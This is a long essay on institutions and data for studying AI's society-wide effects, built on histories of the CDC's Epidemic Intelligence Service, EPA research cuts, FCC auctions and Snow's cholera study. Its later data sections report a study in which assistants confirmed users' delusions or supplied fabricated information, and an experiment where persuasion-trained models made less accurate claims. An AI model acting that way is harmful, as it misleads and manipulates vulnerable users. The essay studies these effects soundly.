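### Learning epidemiology on real outbreaks

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began in 1946 as the Communicable Disease Center, a successor to wartime programmes against malaria and typhus. It was obscure, and the states ran most public health work. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, describes how the agency had to persuade Congress, the Public Health Service and individual states to give it money and powers. It won them over with services they lacked, such as epidemiological advice, reference laboratories and rapid help during outbreaks.

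Alexander Langmuir left Johns Hopkins University in 1949 to become CDC's first chief epidemiologist. He believed that people learn field epidemiology in the field, and during the Korean War he could justify government funding for this training. A biological attack might at first look like an ordinary cluster of illness, so the country needed investigators who could tell the difference. In 1951 he founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) as an early warning system against biological warfare (Schultz and Schaffner, 2015, *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*). Its first class consisted of 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer (CDC, *Timeline*).

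The training suited natural epidemics just as well. Kelsey (2006), in *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive*, a history of the officers who ran the programme, writes that Langmuir meant this training to be the cornerstone of the agency's relations with the states. When a state health department could not explain an outbreak, it asked for help, and the CDC sent trainees. Working by request limited the agency's power, but it meant that somebody was waiting for each answer and could act on it.

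The programme's reputation dates from 1955, when a new polio vaccine began causing polio. The Surgeon General asked Langmuir for a surveillance system to measure the problem. Within days his staff traced the cases to vaccine from a single manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, and Langmuir then accurately predicted the size of the outbreak.

Officers still serve for two years. They take a course of about four weeks, then work at the CDC or in a state or local health department under experienced supervisors, many of them former officers. Each must join a field investigation, evaluate a system for tracking disease, analyse health data and present the results in writing and in person. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* reports that classroom teaching makes up only about 5 percent of the training and that more than 500 people apply each year for about 80 places.

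By February 2026 the programme had 4,175 alumni, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist and colleagues, 2022) counts the alumni among holders of five senior posts, mostly between 2000 and 2016. They included 61 of 175 state epidemiologists, 29 of 50 directors of CDC centers, and 70 of the 78 epidemiologists whom the CDC had posted to state and city health departments to prepare for emergencies. Four of the 12 CDC directors between 1953 and 2016 were also alumni.

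These figures do not prove that the training produced the leaders. Most of the evaluators worked for the CDC, and they chose posts with accessible records. The programme also rejects five out of six applicants, so some of its alumni would have become leaders even if it had taught them nothing. Two-thirds of the alumni who became state epidemiologists had spent their fellowship in a state or local health department, compared with about half of all the alumni in the five posts. This suggests that the placements mattered, although people who wanted state careers may have asked for them.

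Whatever the cause, the result helped epidemiology as a field, because former officers ran the departments that hired epidemiologists and knew what good work looked like. Since 1980 the CDC has also supported 48 similar programmes covering 60 countries, which had produced more than 3,000 graduates by 2015.

### Research inside a regulator

President Nixon created the EPA in 1970 by merging offices from several departments, and most of the laboratories went to a new Office of Research and Development. Its scientists tracked pollutants, tested their toxicity and developed ways to clean them up. *EPA's Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that the office could usually decide which projects to support and whether to do the work itself or pay outsiders through grants. The office also wrote the reviews that begin each cycle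 of the Clean Air Act.

A regulator with a rule due next year is tempted to spend its whole research budget on that rule. Congress tried to prevent this at the EPA through a 1981 research act. The act required the agency to run a separate programme of continuing, long-term research and to give it 15 percent of research funding, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026).

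Keeping researchers in their own office risked isolating them from the agency's scientific needs. The same briefing cites reports by the National Academy of Sciences and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that raised this concern. A toxicologist who works beside the people drafting a water rule learns early which uncertainty is delaying them.

But those colleagues also have deadlines and may want a particular answer. The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, issued five reports on scientists who said officials had retaliated against them for expressing differing scientific opinions. The five scientists had worked on chemical safety reviews in one of the agency's regulatory offices, so the research office's separation from those offices may have protected its staff from some of this pressure.

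### A few economists at the FCC

Evan Kwerel, an economist on the FCC's staff, worked on spectrum auctions without a dedicated research office or the authority to direct anyone. In a working paper, Kwerel and Felker (1985) argued for auctioning licences, eight years before Congress allowed it. In spring 1993, Kwerel and an FCC engineer, Williams, went further and argued for spectrum rights that owners could divide, combine and trade.

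Kwerel himself says in the Technology Policy Institute interview *Evan Kwerel on the Origins of Spectrum Auctions* (2022) that their arguments did not move Congress. Mobile phones had made spectrum valuable, a 1990 budget law required Congress to fund new spending, and the Clinton administration needed revenue. But because of the earlier work, the FCC had someone who had already thought about auctions when it had one year to run one.

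Kwerel drafted the design section of the FCC's proposal, but the agency eventually used a different design. He and Felker had written in 1985 that the FCC should sell related licences simultaneously, but he did not know how to do that, so he proposed selling them in sequence, with an extra bid for the whole set, as estate sales sometimes do. The draft cited many economics papers. Telephone companies apparently concluded that the FCC would take economics seriously, and they hired leading auction theorists, including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who later won the Nobel Prize. When Kwerel looked for an adviser for the FCC, almost everyone already had a client. Preston McAfee, who was working for a bidder, suggested John McMillan.

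Milgrom then came in to explain a simultaneous auction run in repeated rounds, and Kwerel dropped his own plan in favour of it. The head of Kwerel's office objected that he did not want the FCC to be "a beta test site". Reed Hundt, the chairman, had an aide ask Kwerel which design was best and ask a colleague, who would help build the system, whether the new design was feasible. After both backed it, Hundt committed the agency to it. The FCC hired experimental economists at the California Institute of Technology to test designs and prepared a manual backup in case the software failed. For the first sale, Kwerel found ten nationwide paging licences, which were important enough that people would notice a success but not so valuable that a failure would be a disaster.

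Kwerel was describing his own achievements to friendly interviewers nearly 30 years later, but his main claim is fairly modest. He thinks the need for money would have led to auctions without him, probably with sealed bids or with licences sold one by one. By his account, a few insiders improved the design, mainly because one of them could recognise a better idea than his own.

They could do so much because economists outside government had spent decades developing auction theory. Someone doing Kwerel's job in an AI ministry would have much less to draw on, since nobody has a comparably developed theory of how human influence survives in an economy run largely by AI.

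The FCC also shows how quickly an agency can stop looking for new ideas. Once the software for its first auction design worked, Kwerel pushed for auctions that would let bidders name a price for a package of licences. Staff who had become good at repeating the existing process resisted. The FCC got round this resistance by hiring an outside firm for a later auction, which bought spectrum from television stations and resold it to phone companies.

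### Political control, cuts and closure

In May 2025 the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that scientists from the research office would move into the offices that write regulations. Others would join a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, within the administrator's office. A formal notice of job cuts followed in July. EPA (2025) said that its wider restructuring would save $748.8 million. The research office then had 1,540 positions, and up to 1,155 scientists could lose their jobs, according to agency documents cited in PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*.

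The office lost most of its staff over the following months, and in February 2026 the EPA told Congress that it would eliminate the office. By then 132 of about 1,500 staff remained, according to *Please Prevent EPA from Reprogramming Appropriated Funds* (2026), a letter from 86 health and environmental organisations and individuals. In April Friedman (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that 124 researchers were left. One doctor who specialised in lung health had moved to a finance office, and an epidemiologist had a new job issuing hazardous waste permits.

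The agency disputed much of that report. EPA's *FACT CHECK* (2026) said that the agency had laid off no one in the research office as part of the reorganisation, that only 34 of the 124 would have to relocate, and that the new office had about 500 staff. It added that a political appointee had led the old office under President Biden too.

The two sets of numbers conflict less than the language around them. Even if all 500 people in the new office came from the old one, and none were among the 132, nearly 870 others had either moved to another part of the EPA or left. The agency had offered several rounds of paid resignation, so it could have lost many staff without layoffs. Neither side said how many of the 870 still do research, which is the most important figure.

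Congress had not agreed to all this. It provided $501.4 million for the EPA's research programmes in 2025, and the administration asked for $299 million for 2026. The House committee accepted the request, while the Senate committee proposed $491.4 million and immediately halting the office's closure. The final spending act for 2026 told the EPA to keep enough staff to meet its duties, including the long-term research required by the 1981 law. The 86 signatories argued that closing the office would breach the spending act, but a legal duty to do research evidently does not guarantee that the researchers keep their jobs.

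Political control of the remaining work became more explicit. At a House hearing in June 2026, members questioned Maureen Gwinn, the senior science official in the new office, about her memo setting out a "no surprises" policy. Nextgov's *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026) reports that Gwinn confirmed the memo was partly meant to keep research in line with the administration's priorities. She also acknowledged some delays to projects touching on subjects covered by executive orders. When the committee's Republican chairman asked whether science at the agency had grown stronger or weaker, Gwinn said it was too early to give a yes or no answer.

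The clearest figures on the EPA's scientific output come from a critic, the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). It counted 339 peer-reviewed papers by EPA scientists in 2024, 19 percent fewer in 2025, and 61 by early May 2026. In *Sharp Dropoff in EPA Scientific Publications* (2026), PEER projected 183 for the whole year. It also noted that papers can take years to appear, and that the highest count, 432, came in 2018, during President Trump's first term.

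That delay makes the drop hard to interpret. Most papers published in early 2026 probably describe work that began before the reorganisation, so the drop may come from authors leaving or from slower approval of finished papers. Any studies the EPA never started will not lower the count for some time.

Some of the agency's published analysis has also disappeared. Mulkey reported in *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* (2026) that the EPA's latest release of air pollution data lacked the usual analysis of cancer risk. The EPA took down its main page on climate change research in September 2026, according to *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, 2026).

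In February 2025, CDC leaders warned first-year Epidemic Intelligence Service officers that they would probably lose their jobs, but the officers were apparently spared, CBS News reported. A hiring freeze then threatened to halve the programme until the health department granted an exemption, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze*. The CDC's 2026 update lists 95 officers in the 2024 and 2025 classes. If that is the total for both, it is well below the roughly 160 officers that two classes of the earlier size would have had.

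A younger CDC fellowship, created to improve laboratory safety, lost most of its scientists in the same round of dismissals, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Wittenberg and Borst (2025) reported in *Trump admin guts CDC's climate and environment offices* that layoffs in April 2025 hit the agency's environmental health divisions, including staff who worked on lead poisoning.

Cuts to CDC funding affect state and local health departments because they receive about 80 percent of the agency's domestic funding. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* found that the CDC issued 71.9 percent less in project grants in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024.

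A government can dismantle in a year or two an agency that took decades to build, as Congress did when it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A field can survive this if its members have other employers, as epidemiologists do in universities, hospitals, state governments and other countries. A young field whose members nearly all depend on one agency might not recover.

### The public bodies for AI

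Four public bodies do work on AI that resembles some part of what these agencies do. They differ widely in what they may study and whom they can compel to answer.

| Body | Remit | Staff and money | Legal powers | Work on society-wide effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and studies safeguards, with an emphasis on security | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | None over developers, who give access by agreement | Research teams, but no legal duty |
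| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary standards and tests, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Probably a few dozen staff; up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | None over developers | None in the remit set in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and promotes the use of AI | More than 125 staff (2025); about €46.5 million at its start | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and seek fines | A duty to supervise "systemic risk" from models |
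| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | 40 outside experts, with support from UN staff | None | A broad duty to assess, but no research laboratory |

The British institute has done the most relevant research. Its 2025 research agenda included "societal resilience" and "human influence" alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. In an experiment published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to supply plenty of information made the models more convincing but tended to make their claims less accurate. In a survey included in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, about a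 third of respondents said they had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year.

These are measurements of a population, which most AI safety research does not provide. But they track how AI affects people's opinions and habits, and would not detect if officials in a government department had stopped making real decisions. The teams also exist at the government's discretion. When ministers renamed the institute from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They could narrow its remit again without a vote in Parliament.

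The institute works by agreement, as the CDC did with state health departments. Those departments called in Langmuir's trainees because they wanted to know what was making people ill, but a developer that lets the institute test a model is itself being investigated, and can become less cooperative if the results embarrass it. Agreements with developers are also poorly suited to studying effects that no single developer causes, because the thousands of organisations that use the models have the evidence.

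The American centre has a narrower remit. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, dropping "Safety" from its title, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That September, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their performance, their security and how often they repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives. The last test touches on public opinion, but it measures what the models write, not how it affects readers. The centre also has little money compared with other research agencies. Congress gave the EPA's research programmes about 50 times as much in 2025 as it had set aside for the centre in 2024.

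The EU AI Office is the only one of the four with real legal force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent panel of scientists can alert the office to systemic risks. The office's main publication in this area is the code of practice for developers. Its "AI for Societal Good" unit promotes beneficial uses, such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and does not study harm. An official at the office who wanted to know whether people were losing influence over the economy would have to connect the question to a particular model.

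The UN panel has the widest remit. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and asked for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend any, with the first due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Gradual disempowerment fits easily within the "impacts" in the panel's remit, so the panel could review the subject every year and list what researchers still do not know, as CASAC is supposed to do for air pollution. However, the panel summarises existing research and does not carry out new studies. On the loss of human influence, that research consists of arguments and a few early indicators, and the panel cannot pay anyone to repeat the measurements the following year.

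## Records and data that outside researchers can use

To repeat a measurement every year, researchers need records that somebody keeps the same way whether or not anyone is studying them. Epidemiology developed around one such set of records, the English death registers, which John Snow used in 1854 to compare two water companies.

Seven properties make records useful to outsiders:

- Compulsory reporting: the law obliges someone to report each event, so people with something to hide cannot simply stay out.
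- Full coverage: the records take in the whole population, and not only a church's members or a company's customers.
- Standard categories: two clerks who meet the same case enter it under the same heading.
- A known denominator: somebody has counted the people, houses or decisions among which the events occurred, so a count can become a rate.
- Linkage: an address, name or code lets a researcher join one record to another.
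- Continuity: the series runs for years, and notes explain any change of definition.
- Access: people outside the body that keeps the records can examine them.

The English registers acquired these properties one at a time, over about 40 years.

### The Registration Act of 1836

Farewell and Johnson (2010), in *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics*, trace British health statistics to three sources. Parish clergy registered baptisms, weddings and funerals from 1538. London's parish clerks published weekly Bills of Mortality, which counted burials and later listed causes of death. A national census counted the living from 1801, providing a denominator for calculating rates.

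The Bills left out people buried outside Anglican ground, and from about 1830 some parishes stopped sending in figures. For a while the Bills overlapped with the new weekly returns, and comparing the two shows how much the Bills missed. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* (Krylova and Earn, 2020) reports 34 smallpox deaths in the Bills for 1842 and 357 in the weekly returns. The returns also covered a larger area, so faulty reporting explains only part of the difference.

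Parliament's immediate concern was legal proof. According to UK Parliament, people struggled to prove a birth or death because parish registers recorded only christenings and burials. Nonconformists (Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England) had particular trouble, and the National Archives lists their grievances among the reasons for an 1833 select committee.

*A cuckoo in the nest?* (Higgs, 1996) argues that historians have made too much of religion and medicine. It holds that the new system was mainly a register of property rights, since an heir might have to prove a parent's death or a date of birth, and that arguments over poor relief also shaped it. Later use of the system gives this account some support. According to the paper's notes, people made 25,407 searches of the central registers in 1875 and obtained 19,639 certificates. The demand for legal proof was evidently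 large, though these figures cannot prove what Parliament intended in 1836.

Civil registration was connected with poor relief through its staff. In 1839 the Registrar-General, who ran the system, reported that 1,021 of the 2,193 registrars of births and deaths were already officers of poor law unions, the local bodies that administered relief. This may mean only that the government used the administration it had. Cullen's *The Making of the Civil Registration Act of 1836* treats the Act as the start of modern vital statistics in England and Wales. That claim is about the Act's results, so it is compatible with Higgs's account of its purpose.

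Cause of death was a late addition to the bill, missing from the version of 21 June 1836 but included in the version of 21 July. William Farr, who compiled the medical statistics of the General Register Office (GRO) for four decades, explained the change in his annual *Letter to the Registrar General on the Causes of Death in England*, for 1872. He wrote that the House of Lords inserted the entry and the Commons accepted it after the British Association, a scientific society, had urged its importance. The reformer Edwin Chadwick later claimed the credit.

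Medical researchers therefore got their data at little extra cost. Concerns about property, religion and poor relief had already justified a national network of registrars, and recording causes of death required only one more column in the register. Parliament might well have refused to pay 2,000 officials to collect causes of death alone.

### Getting doctors to name diseases

At first the column was unreliable because the Act did not require a doctor to certify the cause of death. A relative, an attendant or the occupier of the house reported it to the registrar, and few registrars could correct a mistake. Only 527 registrars, about a quarter, came from medicine. Another 500 were relieving officers, who dealt with claims for poor relief, and 437 were in trade.

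The GRO asked the medical profession for help. In *General Registration of Diseases*, a notice in a medical journal of July 1837, the heads of the Royal College of Physicians, the Royal College of Surgeons and the Society of Apothecaries pledged to give "an authentic name of the fatal disease" in every case under their care, and urged other practitioners to do the same. A doctor would leave a written statement with the family, who would show it to the registrar. The column in the register had room for about ten words, so doctors were to give the name of the disease without a history of the symptoms, and to use the common name wherever it was precise enough.

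The pledge was not binding, but most doctors cooperated. In 1845 the GRO sent every qualified practitioner a book of blank certificates and told registrars to ignore certificates from anyone without a recognised diploma. This gave doctors their own reason to take part, because a valid certificate distinguished them from the quacks they competed with. Parliament did not make certificates compulsory until 1874, when only a small minority of doctors still had to be compelled. A doctor who refused a certificate without reasonable excuse then faced a penalty of up to 40 shillings.

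Doctors also saw the Act differently from lawyers. *First Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, &c. in England*, an 1839 review in a medical journal, called the registration of exact causes of death the Act's most important feature. The reviewer singled out Farr's analysis of 141,607 deaths from the second half of 1837.

Farr had found those entries hard to use. In the letter for 1875, he recalled that the same disease appeared under several names and that coroners' juries wrote phrases such as "visitation of God". He tried two existing classifications of disease, but neither fitted what people had written in the registers. He then devised his own, with "special reference" to the causation and prevention of death. It had one group for epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases, another for sporadic diseases, and a third for violent or other external causes.

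The system for classifying deaths was thus designed partly to help prevent them. If a town's epidemic group was unusually large, drains or clean water might prevent some of its deaths. Farr wanted individual entries to suggest remedies too. The registers for 1872 attributed 790 deaths only to burns, which suggested no remedy. For another 373, they recorded that the victim's clothes had caught fire, which suggested a need for fireguards and less flammable dresses.

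The GRO did not tabulate causes of death for 1843 to 1846, and until 1869 it counted typhoid fever under typhus, a different disease. Farr's notes warned users about these breaks in the series, and he interpreted trends cautiously. Deaths attributed to cancer rose from 3.15 per 10,000 people a year in the 1850s to 4.37 in 1872, but he thought the increase might be only apparent, because doctors had become better at finding tumours in internal organs.

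Outsiders used the published tables for their own research. *Mapmaking and Mapthinking* (Arnold-Forster, 2018) describes how the physician Alfred Haviland used them to map deaths from cancer, heart disease and tuberculosis across England and Wales. Haviland concluded that something in certain rural environments produced cancer, and anyone who doubted this could check the same figures.

### Snow's comparison of two water companies

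In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake up the Thames, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept drawing water at Battersea. The two had once competed for customers, so in much of south London both companies' pipes ran down the same streets, and next-door neighbours often drank different water. This in effect divided about 300,000 people, rich and poor, into two groups that differed in little except their water supply.

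The General Register Office's *Cholera and the London water supply*, published in November 1853, compared cholera deaths across whole districts. Districts that relied mainly on the Southwark and Vauxhall Company had 94 deaths per 100,000 people in 13 weeks, compared with 61 in districts that it shared with the Lambeth Company. The average for a shared district hides the effect of the water because it combines both companies' customers.

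When cholera returned in July 1854, John Snow set out to learn which company supplied water to each house where someone had died. He describes his method in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*. He took the deaths for the first four weeks from the General Register Office's weekly returns, and for the next three weeks the office let him copy addresses from its registers. Many tenants did not know who supplied their water because the landlord paid for it, so Snow looked for the receipt or tested the water for salt. Southwark and Vauxhall's water contained nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon that summer because seawater had come up the river, while Lambeth's contained about one.

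In those seven weeks, 1,263 people died of cholera after falling ill in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 98 in houses supplied by Lambeth. Southwark and Vauxhall supplied 40,046 houses and Lambeth 26,107, so the death rates were 315 and 37 per 10,000 houses, a ratio of between eight and nine to one. The ratio of the raw counts is higher, at nearly 13 to one, because Southwark and Vauxhall supplied more houses.

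| What Snow needed | Where it came from | What he could not have done without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera deaths, with addresses | GRO weekly returns and registers | Find the houses |
| The company supplying each house | Receipts, residents and the salt test | Divide the deaths between the companies |
| Total houses supplied by each company | A return made to Parliament | Turn counts into rates |
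| Houses supplied by each company in each sub-district | A Board of Health report, which reached him about two years later | Compare neighbours with neighbours |

The last row affects how to interpret the rates of 315 and 37. Of the 1,263 deaths, 738 happened in sub-districts where Southwark and Vauxhall had no competitor, so the two rates compare all the customers of one company with all the customers of the other. Some of the difference could be due to poorer or more crowded districts. For the last three weeks, Snow also had to estimate the water supply in most of the districts without Lambeth pipes, using the proportions from the first four weeks.

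In 1856, house counts for each sub-district let John Snow compare cholera death rates among customers of the Lambeth water company and the Southwark and Vauxhall company. Southwark and Vauxhall's customers had died at a much higher rate in every sub-district that both companies supplied. The counts were still incomplete, because they left out streets without a cholera death, which contained about a ninth of all the houses.

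Snow had no right to the addresses and got them only because the GRO was willing to share them. Farr was struck by the early results and had registrars across south London record the water supply of every house where someone died of cholera. The registrars had no chemical test for identifying the supply, and in the last ten weeks of the epidemic they could not establish it for 601 of 3,564 deaths. But within weeks a researcher's question had become part of an official record, which a private investigator could never have arranged.

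### Bids and preference lists

Market designers mainly use bids and preference lists. Unlike the death registers, these data do not exist until somebody runs a market, and they usually belong to whoever runs it. A school district holds the lists that families submit, and the organisation that runs the medical residency match holds those of young doctors and hospitals. Outside researchers normally need the operator's agreement to use them. The FCC, however, publishes the bids from its spectrum auctions.

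These records do well on several of the seven properties. Everyone who wants a place must submit a list in a fixed format, and the operator knows exactly how many people took part. However, how to interpret a list depends on the rules for assigning places. Until 2005, Boston's schools gave places first to children who had listed them as their top choice. A family that preferred a crowded school, A, might rank a safer one, B, first for fear of losing both, and the record would then show B as its first choice.

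In the student-proposing version of the Gale and Shapley procedure, a family that can rank as many schools as it likes cannot gain by misstating its preferences, so its list is better evidence of what it wants. Market designers can therefore improve their data by changing the assignment rule, an option epidemiologists don't have when they study deaths.

This arrangement suits a field whose questions come from clients, but it works less well for questions no client has asked, and it provides no information about people who never entered the market. Most data on how people use AI is closer to a preference list than to a death register, because companies collect it while running a product.

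### What exists for AI

The table scores the main sources, as of December 2026, against the seven properties, with the registers that Snow used for comparison.

| Source | Compulsory | Coverage | Standard categories | Denominator | Linkage | Continuity | Outside access | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death registers, 1854 | Partly | Nearly full | Yes | Yes | By address | Mostly | By permission | Parliament |
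| Anthropic and OpenAI usage reports | No | Own users | Partly | Partly | By occupation | Partly | Totals only | The company |
| Claude disempowerment study | No | One product, one week | Its own | Conversations | No | No | Totals and method | Anthropic |
| Official business surveys | In some countries | Sample | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Secure facilities | Governments |
| Official labour surveys | In some countries | Sample | Yes, but rarely for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments |
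| Article 40 requests | Yes | Designated platforms | No | Varies | Possible | No | Vetted researchers | Regulators can refuse |

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. It sorts samples of Claude conversations by the tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, so economists can compare the results with official figures on jobs and pay. It also estimates how often users hand over a whole task and how often they work through it with Claude. These estimates are relevant to gradual disempowerment, though a transcript does not show whether anyone later checked the work.

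OpenAI's counterpart, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to more than 70 percent a year later. For some users, the researchers also linked ChatGPT use to job information, using a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. Of the company studies, this one came closest to Snow's method of joining two records that different bodies had collected.

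Neither company has to publish anything, and each chooses its own sample and most of its own categories. If one reports that 10 percent of conversations concern health and the other reports 6 percent, the difference may be due to their users or to how they define the category.

The study of disempowerment in Claude conversations comes closest to society-level alignment. Sharma and colleagues used 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. For example, occasionally asking for the assistant's opinion on a moral question counted as mild, while systematically leaving moral judgement to it counted as severe.

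Severe distortion of belief, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

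These figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. They found users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and taking regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018 percent. Both are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely return to the conversation to say so.

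The ratings are less certain than the narrow margins of error suggest. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would come within one level on every case except the severe ones. The first screening also wrongly excluded about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward.

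The denominator is also a problem. Snow counted houses, which were a rough unit, but each stayed in one place and had one water supply. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time, so they could not tell which conversations came from the same person. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion. Those could come from 76,000 people having one such conversation each or from a much smaller group who return every day, and the two cases would call for different remedies.

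Snow also used death records that the water companies did not control. The registrars who kept them had no interest in which company supplied each house. In the Claude study, the same transcript provides both the record of exposure and the evidence of harm, and the company that made the assistant holds it. A study closer to Snow's would compare users of two assistants on outcomes recorded elsewhere, such as debts, divorces or errors in tax returns.

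Two of the paper's four authors gave Anthropic as their affiliation. The company let them publish results that don't reflect particularly well on it, and they released the classifier's instructions so that another laboratory could run the same test on its own data. Outside researchers can't rerun the test on the original conversations, and Anthropic can decline to repeat it. The rise reported from user feedback, clearest after May 2025, is ambiguous in the same way as Farr's cancer figures. Resolving that ambiguity would require taking a random sample the same way every year.

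Unlike company data, official surveys take their samples from national business registers, so researchers know which population of firms the results represent. Approved researchers can also use secure facilities to link individual answers to a firm's size, wages and output. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes yearly figures for firms with at least ten employees. It found that 13.5 percent of them used AI in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025.

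The survey questions are much cruder. A restaurant that translates its menu with a chatbot and a bank that uses a model to decide on loans both count as users of AI. Changes to the questions also make results hard to compare over time. In late 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the reported rate jumped from roughly 10 percent to roughly 17 percent. Labour force surveys have used stable definitions of jobs, hours and pay for decades. They could show workers losing income, but they were not designed to record whether AI had taken over the work, so economists have to infer it from the occupations that seem most exposed.

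Governments can cut these surveys or drop a question, but they usually have to do so in public, whereas a company can stop a study of its own users without telling anyone that the study existed.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal route to data that companies would rather keep private. It applies to the very large platforms and search engines that must assess their systemic risks under Article 34. A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, show that the data will be secure, and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends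 the company a formal request that the company must answer.

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, so researchers have had little time to complete studies under them. The European Commission has begun enforcing a separate provision, which covers data that anyone can see on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X, the social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data.

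Article 40's main weakness for society-level alignment is its scope. Each request must concern systemic risks in the EU on a designated service, a requirement that excludes many chatbots. Researchers can ask only for data that the platform holds, and each project gets its own extract. Two teams studying how recommendation systems affect political debate could receive different variables for different months, and neither would be entitled to the same data the following year. Article 40 thus provides access but not standard categories or continuity, whereas the GRO provided standard categories and continuity first, with access depending on its goodwill.

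### Privacy and trade secrets

Snow's work would break most modern privacy rules. He copied the addresses of the dead, visited their houses, and published the details of the first 334 deaths so that others could check them. A conversation with a chatbot can reveal more than a death certificate, such as an illness, a failing marriage or a plan to leave a job, and it often describes people who have never used the chatbot. Removing names is not enough to protect privacy, because the remaining details can identify the user.

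One way to protect users' privacy is to let only software read the conversations. Clio, the tool used in the Claude study, groups similar conversations and gives researchers a summary of each group, with invented or altered phrases in place of real quotations. Another way is to withhold results based on too few people, as OpenAI did by setting a minimum of 100.

Such thresholds protect individuals but hide rare harms. At a rate of 0.076 percent, 100 severe cases would require about 130,000 conversations, so a cluster in one town or workplace would probably never appear in the data. Snow's count of 98 deaths for the Lambeth Company would have fallen just short of a minimum of 100.

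Secure facilities let researchers work with more detailed records on a computer they cannot copy from, and staff check the results before releasing them. An independent body can also reanalyse confidential data on behalf of critics, as the Health Effects Institute did for the Six Cities study of air pollution and mortality. Or an outside team could send its classifier to a company to run on the company's conversations, and receive only totals. An auditor would need to draw the sample, because otherwise the company would choose which conversations the classifier saw.

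Companies also object that the data is commercially valuable and could be misused. Competitors could see from usage by industry where to sell, and a detailed account of a model's failures might help people get around its safeguards. Article 40 gives a platform 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The procedure sensibly requires the platform to propose another way to meet the researcher's purpose instead of just refusing, and the regulator then decides.

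In an older model, statistical agencies collect turnover and wage data from rival firms under laws that forbid them to publish any single firm's figures. This protects firms less well in an industry with very few of them. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's. Publishing rates instead of totals would avoid most of that problem, since the share of conversations with severe distortion doesn't reveal how many customers a company has. A company might find its rate embarrassing, but that does not make the rate a trade secret.

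AI companies also hold only part of the data researchers need. Ministries and banks are better placed to record whether officials still make real decisions, or whether loan officers ever overrule a model. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require organisations that use them to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the rules give researchers no right to see those logs, and six months is too short to follow a slow change.

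## Funders and places to train

Even good records are of little use until someone with the right training has time to study them. A client will pay for that time when it needs an answer, but it will rarely pay a student to spend years learning a method, or a professor to work on a theory that may never have a buyer. Universities, foundations and general research agencies pay for both, with funding that lasts for years and does not depend on a particular result. This funding also lets researchers choose their own problems. In American public health, that freedom helped produce a strong discipline that lost touch with the health departments it existed to serve.

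### Rockefeller and the schools of public health

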